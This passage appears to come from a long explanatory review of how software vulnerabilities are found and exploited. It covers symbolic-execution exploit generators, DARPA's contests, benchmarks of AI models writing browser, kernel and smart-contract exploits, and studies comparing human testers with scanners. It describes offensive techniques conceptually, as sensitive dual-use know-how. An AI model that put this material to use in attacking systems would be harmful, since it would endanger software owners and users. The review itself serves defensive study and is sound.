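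Because of these protections, attackers often have to combine flaws. Carlini and colleagues explain that a single flaw in the Linux kernel frequently allows only one forbidden action, such as reading the kernel's memory or writing to it. Writing is of little use if the attacker doesn't know where anything is, and she can't change anything just by reading. With one flaw of each kind, she can find the right address and then write to it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026, produced nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two, three or four flaws.

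### What an exploit adds to a test

A scanner that lists those Linux flaws separately does not show that they are more dangerous together. The internet companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview combined low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits, which helped them choose which minor flaws to fix. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, cites both reports. Cloudflare also reported that the model raised few false positives. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that the suspected flaw is real.

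Exploits can also settle disputes over severity. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old memory flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged it unexploitable from the source code alone, because a canary normally stops this kind of overrun. But they had asked the model to write exploits to help with triage, and it wrote one that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of the server. The vulnerable function had no canary because FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions that store text in a certain way, and this one stored numbers.

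A fuzzer's label for a flaw can be misleading too. In 2024 the fuzzer Syzkaller reported a Linux flaw as a forbidden read because its sanitizer reports the first bad access it detects. The code then wrote to the same place, and a forbidden write is far more useful to an attacker than a read.

Large projects need a way to decide which bugs to fix first. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2014) reports that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, had more than 103,000 open bugs in its database in January 2013. A bug with a working exploit clearly belongs near the top of the list.

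A failed attempt at an exploit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 an input that crashed V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It crashed only the debugging version, while the released version returned a harmless error. Someone triaging the report could easily have closed it. GPT-5.4 worked out how to trigger the same flaw in the released version and took control of that version, though only with several protections turned off.

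### Treating an exploit as a set of equations

In 2011, Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that the usual way to decide whether a bug was exploitable was "for a human to think very hard". Their system, AEG, was the first to go from source code to a working exploit with no human help. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of actual input, much as algebra uses *x* in place of a number.

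At each branch, AEG records what the input must satisfy to go that way. If the program continues only when the third byte is above 10, the system notes that condition and moves on. When it reaches a memory overrun, the conditions it has collected describe every input that triggers the bug by that route. It then adds conditions for what the attacker wants, such as making the program jump to her own code. An exploit is any input *x* for which

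bug(*x*) and exploit(*x*) are both true

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, looks for such an *x*. If it finds one, AEG runs the target program on it to confirm that the attack works. If some inputs satisfy bug(*x*) but none satisfies both conditions, the bug is real but AEG has no exploit for it on that path.

Most programs have too many paths to check, so AEG examined only the more promising inputs, such as those long enough to overrun a block of memory. KLEE, a similar tool without this shortcut, found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited.

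AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unreported flaws. It took less than a second to produce one of the exploits, for a program of about 3,400 lines. But AEG needed the source code, and its makers did not try to defeat address randomization or the common protection that stops a computer from running data as code. Sean Heelan developed a similar method in 2009. In a post about his doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, he writes that this approach works in some cases where protections are limited, as on cheap internet-connected devices.

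A later system, Mayhem, did not need source code. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), written by Mayhem's co-creator, describes running it on 37,391 programs from Debian, another version of Linux. It found 13,875 bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command line, or about one for every 55 bugs. Each exploit cost $21. A hacker known as Loki earned $145,000 for three exploits at a 2016 contest, but that price isn't really comparable, because Loki had to break fully updated versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, while Mayhem could succeed on whichever of the Debian programs were weakest.

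### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On August 4, 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest in Las Vegas with no human players. Seven systems received the same unfamiliar programs, without source code. Over 96 rounds, they had to find flaws, patch their own copies and attack their opponents' copies.

DARPA made this feasible by simplifying the computer. Symbolic execution needs a model of every request a program can make to the operating system, such as opening a file or sending a message. Linux has more than 300 such requests, and DARPA's purpose-built operating system had seven. It also had no threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) and no shared memory, according to *cb-multios*, a project that adapts the contest's programs to ordinary computers. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) compares the contest to DARPA's first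 race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. The cars built for that race would have struggled in a city, and the researchers say the systems that competed in the contest would have struggled just as much with real-world software.

The automated system Mechanical Phish was the best at writing exploits, but it succeeded for only 15 of the 82 programs, and the next best system for 11. Mechanical Phish had a list of methods for exploiting particular kinds of crash. A human exploit developer often takes a program through several steps first, so that its memory is in the right state when the flaw takes effect. Mechanical Phish could not go back and add such steps, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to supply a crash with the memory already in that state.

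Mayhem won the contest and its $2 million prize, even though a breakdown partway through stopped it from finding new exploits. *The Only Winning Move* (2016), an analysis of the contest's data, says Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. It kept its lead because systems also scored for keeping their programs secure and running, and lost points whenever they installed a patch. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later calculated that a system that did nothing throughout the contest would have come third, and that Mechanical Phish would have won if it had patched only the programs it could exploit. Mayhem's victory is therefore better evidence of sensible patching than of skill at writing exploits.

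The next day, Mayhem entered the human contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The organizers had adopted DARPA's format so that a machine could take part. Program manager Mike Walker said in DARPA's announcement (2016) that any finish except last "would be shocking".

Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winner, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran the contest. It had often been ahead of some human teams during the game. But the close finish may overstate how well it played, since a similar scoring system had rewarded doing nothing the day before.

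Machines also had some advantages in the contest. Brumley, who also advised the winning human team, recalls that its members suspected a line of code but couldn't see how to exploit it. Mayhem found a way in a fraction of a second because it could track a program state too complicated for a person. Shellphish, the group behind Mechanical Phish, used its system alongside its human players. The system started from inputs the players had made while exploring the programs, and it found more than half of the team's vulnerabilities.

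### From two Firefox exploits to 181

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. It was much worse at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced two working exploits, at a cost of roughly $4,000 according to Anti-Abuse.

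Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, making five attempts on each of 50 crashes. The model produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts (about 72%). In another 29, it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards an exploit. The 181 exploits came from at most 50 different crashes. The target was the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed more to take over a Firefox user's computer.

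Carlini and colleagues then tried a harder target, the Linux kernel. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the kernel, and it picked out 40 as potentially exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those 40 gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but even after several thousand scans it could not get past the kernel's layers of protection to exploit any of them.

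### With the protections on and off

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's results on two new public benchmarks.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, with all the usual protections on. Each model receives the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows where it was. The benchmark measures how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own. To check for memory access, for example, it hides a random number that the exploit must retrieve, so a model can't pass by merely claiming success. The table counts the flaws on which some of the models reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

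| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Most of these models could trigger over half of the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly turn them into attacks. It used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, including in runs where the software prompted it to keep going or wrap up. GPT-5.5 did so with one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

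ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. To succeed, a model had to retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorized code. Wang and colleagues gave each model two hours per flaw with the main protections off, then reran the successful tasks with those protections on. Models often succeeded through a different flaw from the one they had been given, so the researchers counted those cases separately.

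| Model | Retrieved the secret | Used the assigned flaw | Succeeded again with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 94% of GPT-5.4's. They are still worth having, but they seem to help less against stronger models. GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview at breaking in by any route. It trailed by more on the assigned flaws, which matters to a defender assessing how serious a particular flaw is, but an attacker can use any flaw that works.

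Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. Some of those decisions would have been right, since ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code even with the protections off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%, but on that estimate it exploited about 27% of the exploitable ones. ExploitBench uses flaws that are known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, which helps explain why Mythos Preview had a higher success rate there even with the protections on.

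Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They measured success by the money stolen, so even a design flaw counted if a model could use it to steal. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the test and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

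Later models have improved further. Epoch AI describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as modestly better than Mythos Preview. The benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 0.78 on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives Mythos Preview's best average as 9.9 stages out of 16, which would be 0.62 on the same scale.

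### How the models compare with human exploit developers

None of these studies gave human experts and AI models the same flaws and the same amount of time, so the comparisons with people are informal. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. The testers were estimating, and people may estimate badly for work they haven't done.

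ExploitBench provides somewhat better evidence, because human experts had already worked on some of its flaws. For one of them, Seunghyun Lee, an exploit developer and the benchmark's first author, had privately discussed a possible approach with the original exploit's author, and the two had dismissed it as too complex to work reliably. Mythos Preview used that approach to build an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended partly on luck. Bugcrowd, the bug bounty company where Brumley also works, compares the model's skill to that of a trained specialist.

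Cost gives another rough comparison. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, at $204 per attempt, cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who exploits one of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use. The model had the patch to work from, but so do people competing for the reward once a fix is public. The benchmark doesn't test whether an exploit would still work on a slightly different version of V8, though an actual attacker would often need it to.

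Severity ratings often depend on how hard a flaw is to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect protections that work mainly by making attacks tedious to become much weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, such as address randomization, to remain important. If they are right, a company that left a flaw unfixed because exploiting it would take an expert several weeks should reconsider that decision, even if nothing in its software has changed.

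## What happened when people and tools tested the same software

Separate studies of scanners and penetration testers are a poor guide to which a company should use, because each group tested different software with different flaws. A few researchers have had people and tools test the same software and compared the flaws each found.

### Fifteen serious flaws in Condor

Condor distributes computing jobs among many machines, sometimes across several organizations. In 2005 and 2006, a team at the University of Wisconsin searched it for vulnerabilities by hand. They mapped the system's parts, listed what an attacker would most want to reach, such as important configuration files, and worked out which parts trusted which. Then they read the code between an outsider's input and those targets. Their search and a couple of outside reports uncovered fifteen serious flaws, each confirmed with an exploit.

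In *Manual vs. Automated Vulnerability Assessment*, Kupsch and Miller describe running two commercial static analyzers, Fortify and Coverity, on the same version of Condor. They chose these tools because everyone in an informal survey of security practitioners had named them the best.

| Kind of flaw | Known flaws | Found by Fortify | Found by Coverity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug | 7 | 6 | 1 |
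| Design flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All six bugs that Fortify found involved functions well known to be risky, and Kupsch and Miller say a simple text search for those functions could have found them too. Fortify missed the seventh because it was in code for older machines, and the build left that code out.

One of the design flaws was in how Condor checked a user's identity. It accepted a file with a particular name and owner as proof, on the assumption that only the owner or the administrator could have created it. In fact, any user could make a link to someone else's file, and the link would show that person as its owner. To detect this flaw, an analyzer would have to determine why the program was looking at the file.

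Fortify reported 15,466 defects and Coverity 2,686. Kupsch and Miller had time to check only a sample, concentrating on the most serious. Some of those they checked were real but minor security problems, such as ways to crash the program. None was a significant vulnerability that the people had missed.

The results are good evidence that the analyzers missed important flaws, but weaker evidence of what people miss. The list of fifteen consists mostly of flaws that people had already found, so people were bound to score well against it.

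### Three medical records systems

A fairer comparison starts every technique from scratch on the same system. Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams did this in 2011 with two medical records systems, OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) added a third, PatientOS, in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*. They tried systematic testing from a written list, exploratory testing, a web scanner and a static analyzer. The scanner could not test PatientOS because it is not a web application.

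The table shows how many flaws each technique found, with the number per hour of work in brackets.

| System | Systematic testing | Exploratory testing | Web scanner | Static analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 63 (0.55) | 12 (0.40) | 710 (71) | 1,321 (32.4) |
| Tolven eCHR | 36 (0.94) | 0 (0) | 22 (22) | 50 (2.78) |
| PatientOS | 37 (0.55) | 1 (0.07) | not tested | 145 (11.15) |

The static analyzer found the most flaws in every system, and the scanner found the most per hour. The hourly rates include only the time spent reviewing possible flaws, not the time spent setting up the tools. The techniques mostly found different flaws. Static analysis found the most implementation bugs and systematic testing found the most design flaws, so Austin, Holmgreen and Williams recommended using at least those two.

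Exploratory testing looked like a waste of money. Six people spent a combined 30 hours on OpenEMR, and one person spent about 15 hours on each of the other systems, for a total of 13 flaws. (In their text, Elder and colleagues give eight flaws for OpenEMR instead of twelve, but twelve matches both their table and the hourly rate.)

Systematic testing did much better partly because of what its test cases covered. Of the 137 cases, 58 checked whether the system kept proper records of who had done what, and 99 of the 136 flaws the testing found were failures of this kind. Someone improvising a break-in may never think to check whether the system is recording it. The result shows that systematic testing is good at finding the flaws its test cases target, but not that it is better in general.

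The hourly rates still appeared years later in Williams's (2020) slides on finding vulnerabilities. A replication published in 2022 nearly reversed their order.

### OpenMRS, with far more testers

Elder and colleagues applied the same four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Four graduate students collected the data, which took them eleven months of full-time work between them, plus another twenty months part-time.

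For the exploratory testing, 62 students from a graduate security course each spent three hours attacking the system. They filed 484 reports, which the researchers checked and merged into 185 distinct flaws. For the systematic testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases based on an OWASP standard, and two people ran each test. The researchers ran two web scanners and two static analyzers with their default rules.

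| | Systematic testing | Exploratory testing | Web scanners | Static analyzers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| More severe flaws | 32 | 165 | 17 | 142 |
| Found by no other technique | 11 | 157 | 13 | 822 |
| Found per hour, by student teams | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

(An older count of 229 for exploratory testing survives in one sentence of the published paper, but its tables use 185.)

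The exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, a category that includes XSS. The scanners found only 11, even though injection is what they detect best. But the researchers gave the scanners recordings of just six of the systematic tests, and one scanner tended to crash if a recording contained more than about six messages. That scanner still needed between two hours and three days for each of its seven final runs. With better equipment and more setup, the scanners would probably have found more, though Elder and colleagues point out that small companies may well face the same limits.

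Systematic testing found few flaws, but it found at least one in each of the nine OWASP categories that the study could test. The other techniques each found flaws in seven. This time only five test cases concerned record-keeping, and systematic testing found only three flaws of that kind.

The students are an imperfect stand-in for professional penetration testers. Their median industry experience was one year, and most had done little security work. But they did the exploratory testing at the end of the course, after several assignments on OpenMRS, and a professional hired for two weeks wouldn't know the software that well. With 62 students, the exercise was also closer to a bug bounty than to an ordinary penetration test. At 2.22 flaws an hour, one student working alone would have found about seven in three hours.

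Adding students produced many duplicate findings. Together they spent 186 hours and found 185 distinct flaws, about one an hour, which was less than half the average rate for an individual.

### Severe flaws found per hour

A flaw count treats a stolen patient record and an untidy error message as equals. Multiplying each technique's hourly rate by the share of its flaws that were more severe gives a better idea of what an hour of work buys:

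| Technique | Flaws per hour | Share more severe | More severe flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 2.22 | 89% | 2.0 |
| Systematic testing | 0.69 | 86% | 0.6 |
| Web scanners | 0.55 | 74% | 0.4 |
| Static analyzers | 1.17 | 17% | 0.2 |

On these figures, an hour of exploratory testing finds ten times as many severe flaws as an hour spent on a static analyzer's alerts. But the calculation combines the rates from student teams, who each reviewed a small selection of alerts, with the tools' severity shares from the researchers' full runs. The students also replaced one of the researchers' two static analyzers with a different one.

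The reviewer's experience makes a large difference. The researchers estimated that they had confirmed at least 18 flaws an hour with the static analyzers, about fifteen times the students' rate. If 17% of those were severe, they confirmed about three severe flaws an hour, more than the students found by exploring. Experienced penetration testers might also be much faster than students, but the study gives no rate for them. The tenfold advantage is therefore reasonable evidence about beginners but weak evidence about a professional team.

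The ranking also depends on two decisions about severity. Elder and colleagues rechecked severity whenever one technique had found more than 20 flaws of the same type that weren't already marked as minor. They kept 100 XSS flaws from exploratory testing in the more severe group because students had found them so quickly. The static analyzers had flagged 233 functions for cross-site request forgery. In most of these, the code did not specify which types of web request could call the function. The tools had rated these flaws high or worse, but the researchers moved them all to the less severe group.

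If they had decided both cases the other way, exploratory testing would have had 65 more severe flaws and static analysis 375. Their choices seem right, because a script that runs in a doctor's browser can do immediate harm, while the 233 functions could not weaken OpenMRS's protection against request forgery, since it had none. Still, a buyer who relied on the tools' own ratings would have reached the opposite conclusion about which technique found more severe flaws.

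Eight of the twelve student teams whose comments the researchers analysed called effort a disadvantage of manual testing, and none called it an advantage, although in the same assignment the students reported finding flaws fastest by exploring. Waiting for a scanner may feel easier than thinking of attacks for three hours, so a company that asks its staff which technique takes the least effort may get a misleading answer.

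Other evidence also favours static analysis over scanners. Elder and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Scandariato and colleagues in which nine people looked for vulnerabilities with both kinds of tool. They found scanners more fun, but they worked more efficiently with static analyzers and considered static analyzers a better starting point for a new security team. In an earlier comparison by Antunes and Vieira, static analysis found more SQL injection flaws in web services than scanners did, though both raised many false alarms, according to Austin, Holmgreen and Williams.

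### Estimating how many flaws remain

The four techniques found 1,033 distinct flaws in OpenMRS, and 1,003 of them (97%) appeared in only one technique's results. Capture–recapture, which gave an estimate of twelve flaws for the shop, uses this kind of overlap to estimate the total number of flaws.

If one technique finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the method assumes that the second technique found the same share of the first one's list as of all *N* flaws in the system:

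*m*/*a* ≈ *b*/*N*, so *N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

For OpenMRS, the published totals are enough to work out how many flaws each pair of techniques shared:

| Pair | First found | Second found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing and web scanners | 37 | 23 | 6 | 142 |
| Systematic and exploratory testing | 37 | 185 | 24 | 285 |
| Exploratory testing and web scanners | 185 | 23 | 8 | 532 |
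| The two static analyzers | 598 | 235 | 10 | 14,000 |
| Static analysis and everything else | 823 | 211 | 1 | 174,000 |

These estimates are all for the same software. The first is certainly too low, because people and scanners together had already found 211 flaws. The last is absurdly high, since it would mean one flaw for every 14 lines of OpenMRS's Java and JavaScript code.

The first estimate is too low partly because the scanners worked from recordings of the systematic tests. They attacked some of the same pages, so they found more of the same flaws than two independent searches would have, which raised *m* and lowered *N*.

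In the last pair, the static analyzers and the people could hardly find the same flaws. One analyzer reported 56 places where the program might leave a database connection or similar resource open, often only after an unusual error. A person clicking through the application would be unlikely to notice any of them. People did find twelve failures to keep proper records, while the analyzers found none.

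Suppose, as an extreme case, that a system has 100 flaws visible only in the code and 100 visible only from outside, and each technique finds all 100 of its own. No flaws remain, but the overlap, *m*, is zero, so the estimated total is infinite. A small overlap can therefore mean either that many flaws remain or that the techniques find different kinds of flaws, and the formula can't distinguish between them.

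The researchers' counting method may also have understated the overlap. The static analyzers found 58 injection flaws and the other techniques found 126, with none in common, which is surprising because both searched the same application for the same class of flaw. Matching a line of code to a misbehaving web page is difficult, and when the researchers couldn't tell whether two reports had the same cause, they counted them as separate flaws. If they missed just one match, the correct estimate for the last pair would be half as large.

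The estimate of 285 is the most believable. Both techniques involved people attacking the running application without its source code, so they could find the same kinds of flaw. Together they found 198, leaving about 87 that neither found. The true total is probably higher, because students did much of the work for both techniques and people tend to find the easy flaws first. The estimate covers only flaws that testers of this kind could find, not the hundreds that appeared only in the code.

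### What changed between 2011 and 2022

The web scanner went from the fastest technique on OpenEMR, where it found 71 flaws an hour, to the slowest on OpenMRS, where student teams using it found 0.55 an hour. Most of this drop may come from how the two groups of researchers counted.

The earlier studies counted every true alert as a separate flaw. On OpenEMR, for instance, the scanner raised 735 alerts, of which 25 were false, so the study counted 710 flaws. Elder and colleagues instead counted alerts as one flaw if a single repair would fix them all. Their scanners raised 787 true alerts about 23 flaws, or 34 alerts per flaw. Dividing the old rates by 34 gives about two flaws an hour on OpenEMR and 0.6 on Tolven. Elder and colleagues' own rates on OpenMRS ranged from 0.34 to 1.8, so little difference remains after this correction. The adjustment is rough because the ratio surely varies between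 applications, but anyone who compares tools by their alert counts could also be counting the same flaw many times.

Exploratory testing found 2.22 flaws an hour, up from at most 0.40 in the earlier studies. The students knew their target well, and OpenMRS had XSS flaws in many of its forms, so one successful attack could be repeated elsewhere. Both may have raised the rate, but Elder and colleagues can't separate their effects from differences in skill. The earlier studies also had so few testers that one good or bad tester could have changed the rate considerably.

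The most striking change was in the precision of static analysis, which had been 26% on OpenEMR, 8% on PatientOS and 2% on Tolven, where 2,265 of 2,315 alerts were false. On OpenMRS it was 98%, with 20 false alerts out of 962.

Tolven, PatientOS and OpenMRS are all written largely or partly in Java, so the programming language doesn't explain the improvement. The tools had probably improved, since NIST's comparisons also found that the best analyzers had a precision of 78% to 94% on Java programs. But the researchers were also generous about what counted as a true alert. They accepted an alert if the weakness could contribute to an attack, even if nobody knew of a way to use it, and they left out alerts that the tools marked as insignificant. One of the two reviewers accepted all 693 alerts from one analyzer.

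The alerts were highly precise but not easy to use. Only 142 of the 823 flaws were more severe, so a reader would have to go through about six genuine flaws, on average, to find one of those. With the new analyzers, minor problems took up much of the time that the old one had wasted on false alarms. The 233 request-forgery alerts, for example, were correct, but users had little reason to fix those flaws first.

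Scanner precision still depended heavily on the tool and its settings. ZAP's precision was 95%, while the other scanner's was 9%, with 2,597 false alerts. One rule, which looked for ways to reach files outside the permitted folder, produced 2,484 of them. Without that rule, about two thirds of the scanner's remaining alerts would have been true. Someone who knew OpenMRS could have switched the rule off in a few minutes, so comparisons using default settings tend to understate what a tool can do for an experienced user.

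No single technique found all the known flaws in any of the four medical records systems, even though the tools, testers and counting rules differed. The evidence for any particular ranking of the techniques is much weaker. Elder and colleagues estimate that a statistically reliable comparison of how many flaws each technique finds would require testing at least ten to twenty more applications, and testing one had taken them years of combined work.

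### Six applications written twice by AI

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, made this kind of comparison on applications small enough to test many times. He had Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, write six web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. It wrote each one twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a section of general security requirements.

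He then tested all twelve programs with static analyzers, web scanners and manual attacks. He also checked whether they relied on outside components with known flaws, and found none. The tests produced 75 confirmed flaws and 10 false alarms:

| Found by | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Static analyzers only | 28 |
| Web scanners only | 24 |
| Manual testing only | 11 |
| More than one method | 12 |

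Sixty-three of the flaws (84%) were each found by only one method. The overlap was much larger than on OpenMRS, but Andročec also counted much more coarsely, recording each type of flaw once per application even if it appeared on twenty pages. Two methods could therefore be credited with the same flaw after finding it on different pages. Under his rule, the 220 OpenMRS functions that accepted any type of request would count as one flaw.

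The totals understate how useful manual testing was. Of the 75 flaws, 46 were of low severity, and 48 were configuration problems that a tool can easily check for, such as missing security settings in the server's replies. The most severe flaw was in a task management program that gave each user a signed token as proof of identity. The secret key for signing tokens was written in the code, and anyone who knew it could create a token for any user and take over that user's account. Only manual testing demonstrated this attack, while the tools' most severe alert, a report of SQL injection, was false.

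The added security requirements made a larger difference than any one test. The programs written with these requirements had 24 confirmed flaws, none high or critical, while the others had 51, including 13 that were high or critical. Since the assistant wrote each version only once, some of this difference could be chance, though the version with the requirements had fewer flaws in all six pairs.

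Andročec did the manual testing and judged every finding himself, so nobody else checked his severity ratings. He also aimed his manual tests at weaknesses he thought the tools could not recognize, such as whether a customer could change the price of an order. This would be sensible for a company that already owns the tools, since there is little point in paying a person to look for a missing server setting. But this choice partly explains the small overlap between his findings and the tools' findings, and the 11 flaws that only he found do not indicate how many of the other 64 he could have found without the tools.

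## AI agents as testers, on source code and on live systems

The tools in these comparisons either read code or attacked a running program. An AI agent can do both, and can use what it learns from one to decide what to do next, much as a person would.

### From a ranked list of files to a report

Carlini and colleagues describe the routine they used with Mythos Preview. On the shop's code, it would go like this:

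1. The model rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file of fixed settings gets a 1. The image parser, which opens files from strangers, gets a 5.
2. A separate agent starts on each of the top-rated files. It has the source code and a working copy of the program, in a container with no internet access, and a prompt that amounts to "find a vulnerability".
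3. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the parser trusts the dimensions stated in the picture.
4. It builds a picture that should trigger the flaw and runs the parser on it, perhaps with a debugger. If nothing happens, it goes back to step 3.
5. It either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw, with an input that reproduces it.
6. Another agent reads the report and checks whether the flaw is real and interesting. This filters out flaws that would affect one user in a million.

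Giving each agent its own file makes it less likely that hundreds of them will find the same flaw.

This routine removes several limits of the older tools. An agent can write its own harness, and it can write a short script that builds an unusual input instead of waiting for random changes to produce one. It can also check whether a suspected bug is real. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, lists other advantages in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). AI tools can notice that a comment and the code below it disagree, or that the code breaks the rules of a network protocol. They can also check code for platforms on which the project can't run ordinary analyzers. For instance, an agent reading Condor's files would at least have seen the code for older machines that Fortify skipped.

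Agents still need an oracle. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the older Opus 4.6 had found, all turned out to be real. An agent reading the code of the shop's order page could well notice the missing check, but no sanitizer can confirm that orders are meant to be private. Confirming reported bugs also doesn't show how many flaws the agents missed.

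### DARPA's contest with planted flaws

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, planted most of the flaws, which makes it possible to calculate the share found. In the August 2025 final, seven automated systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including curl and Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

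Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share found was up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

Much of this did not require AI. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues that shares its short title with the fuzzing review mentioned earlier, reports what ordinary fuzzing finds on the same flaws:

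| | C programs | Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzing finds it | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the contestants' systems found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The test conditions gave the fuzzer some advantage. The researchers ran it after the contest, only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. The organizers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching. Even so, the contestants' systems missed two flaws that ordinary fuzzing finds.

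The 22 flaws in the middle row show what the language models added. Fifteen were in tasks where the system received a recent change to the code and had to find the flaw in it, which greatly narrows the search. Others required an input that matched a strict pattern or remained harmful after the program decompressed or decoded it. A model can work out such an input from the code. The two C flaws that nobody found required several cryptographic steps in a row, and the models' errors accumulated along the way.

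The final scores are a weaker measure of the systems' ability to find flaws, because they also reflect reliability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept running. Wireshark's compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space, which may have disabled two of the other leading systems. Some systems also discarded correct answers. For example, one flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested an input once rejected it. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

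Patches were harder to check than flaws, because the end of a crash is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct than a crash is that a flaw exists. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code write patches for the crashes, then kept those that stopped the crash and passed the program's own tests. Of these 53 patches, 20 were wrong. Some capped the number of times a loop could run instead of fixing the reason it never ended, and one patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two top-scoring systems did better, but roughly a sixth to a fifth of their patches were also wrong.

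The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and the later analysis reports 25 in ten projects. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison favors the systems because a bounty hunter also has to choose a target and set up the tests. The contest supplied the test harnesses, and the organizers excluded five projects without them from scoring.

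### A number both before and after another

Eight months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

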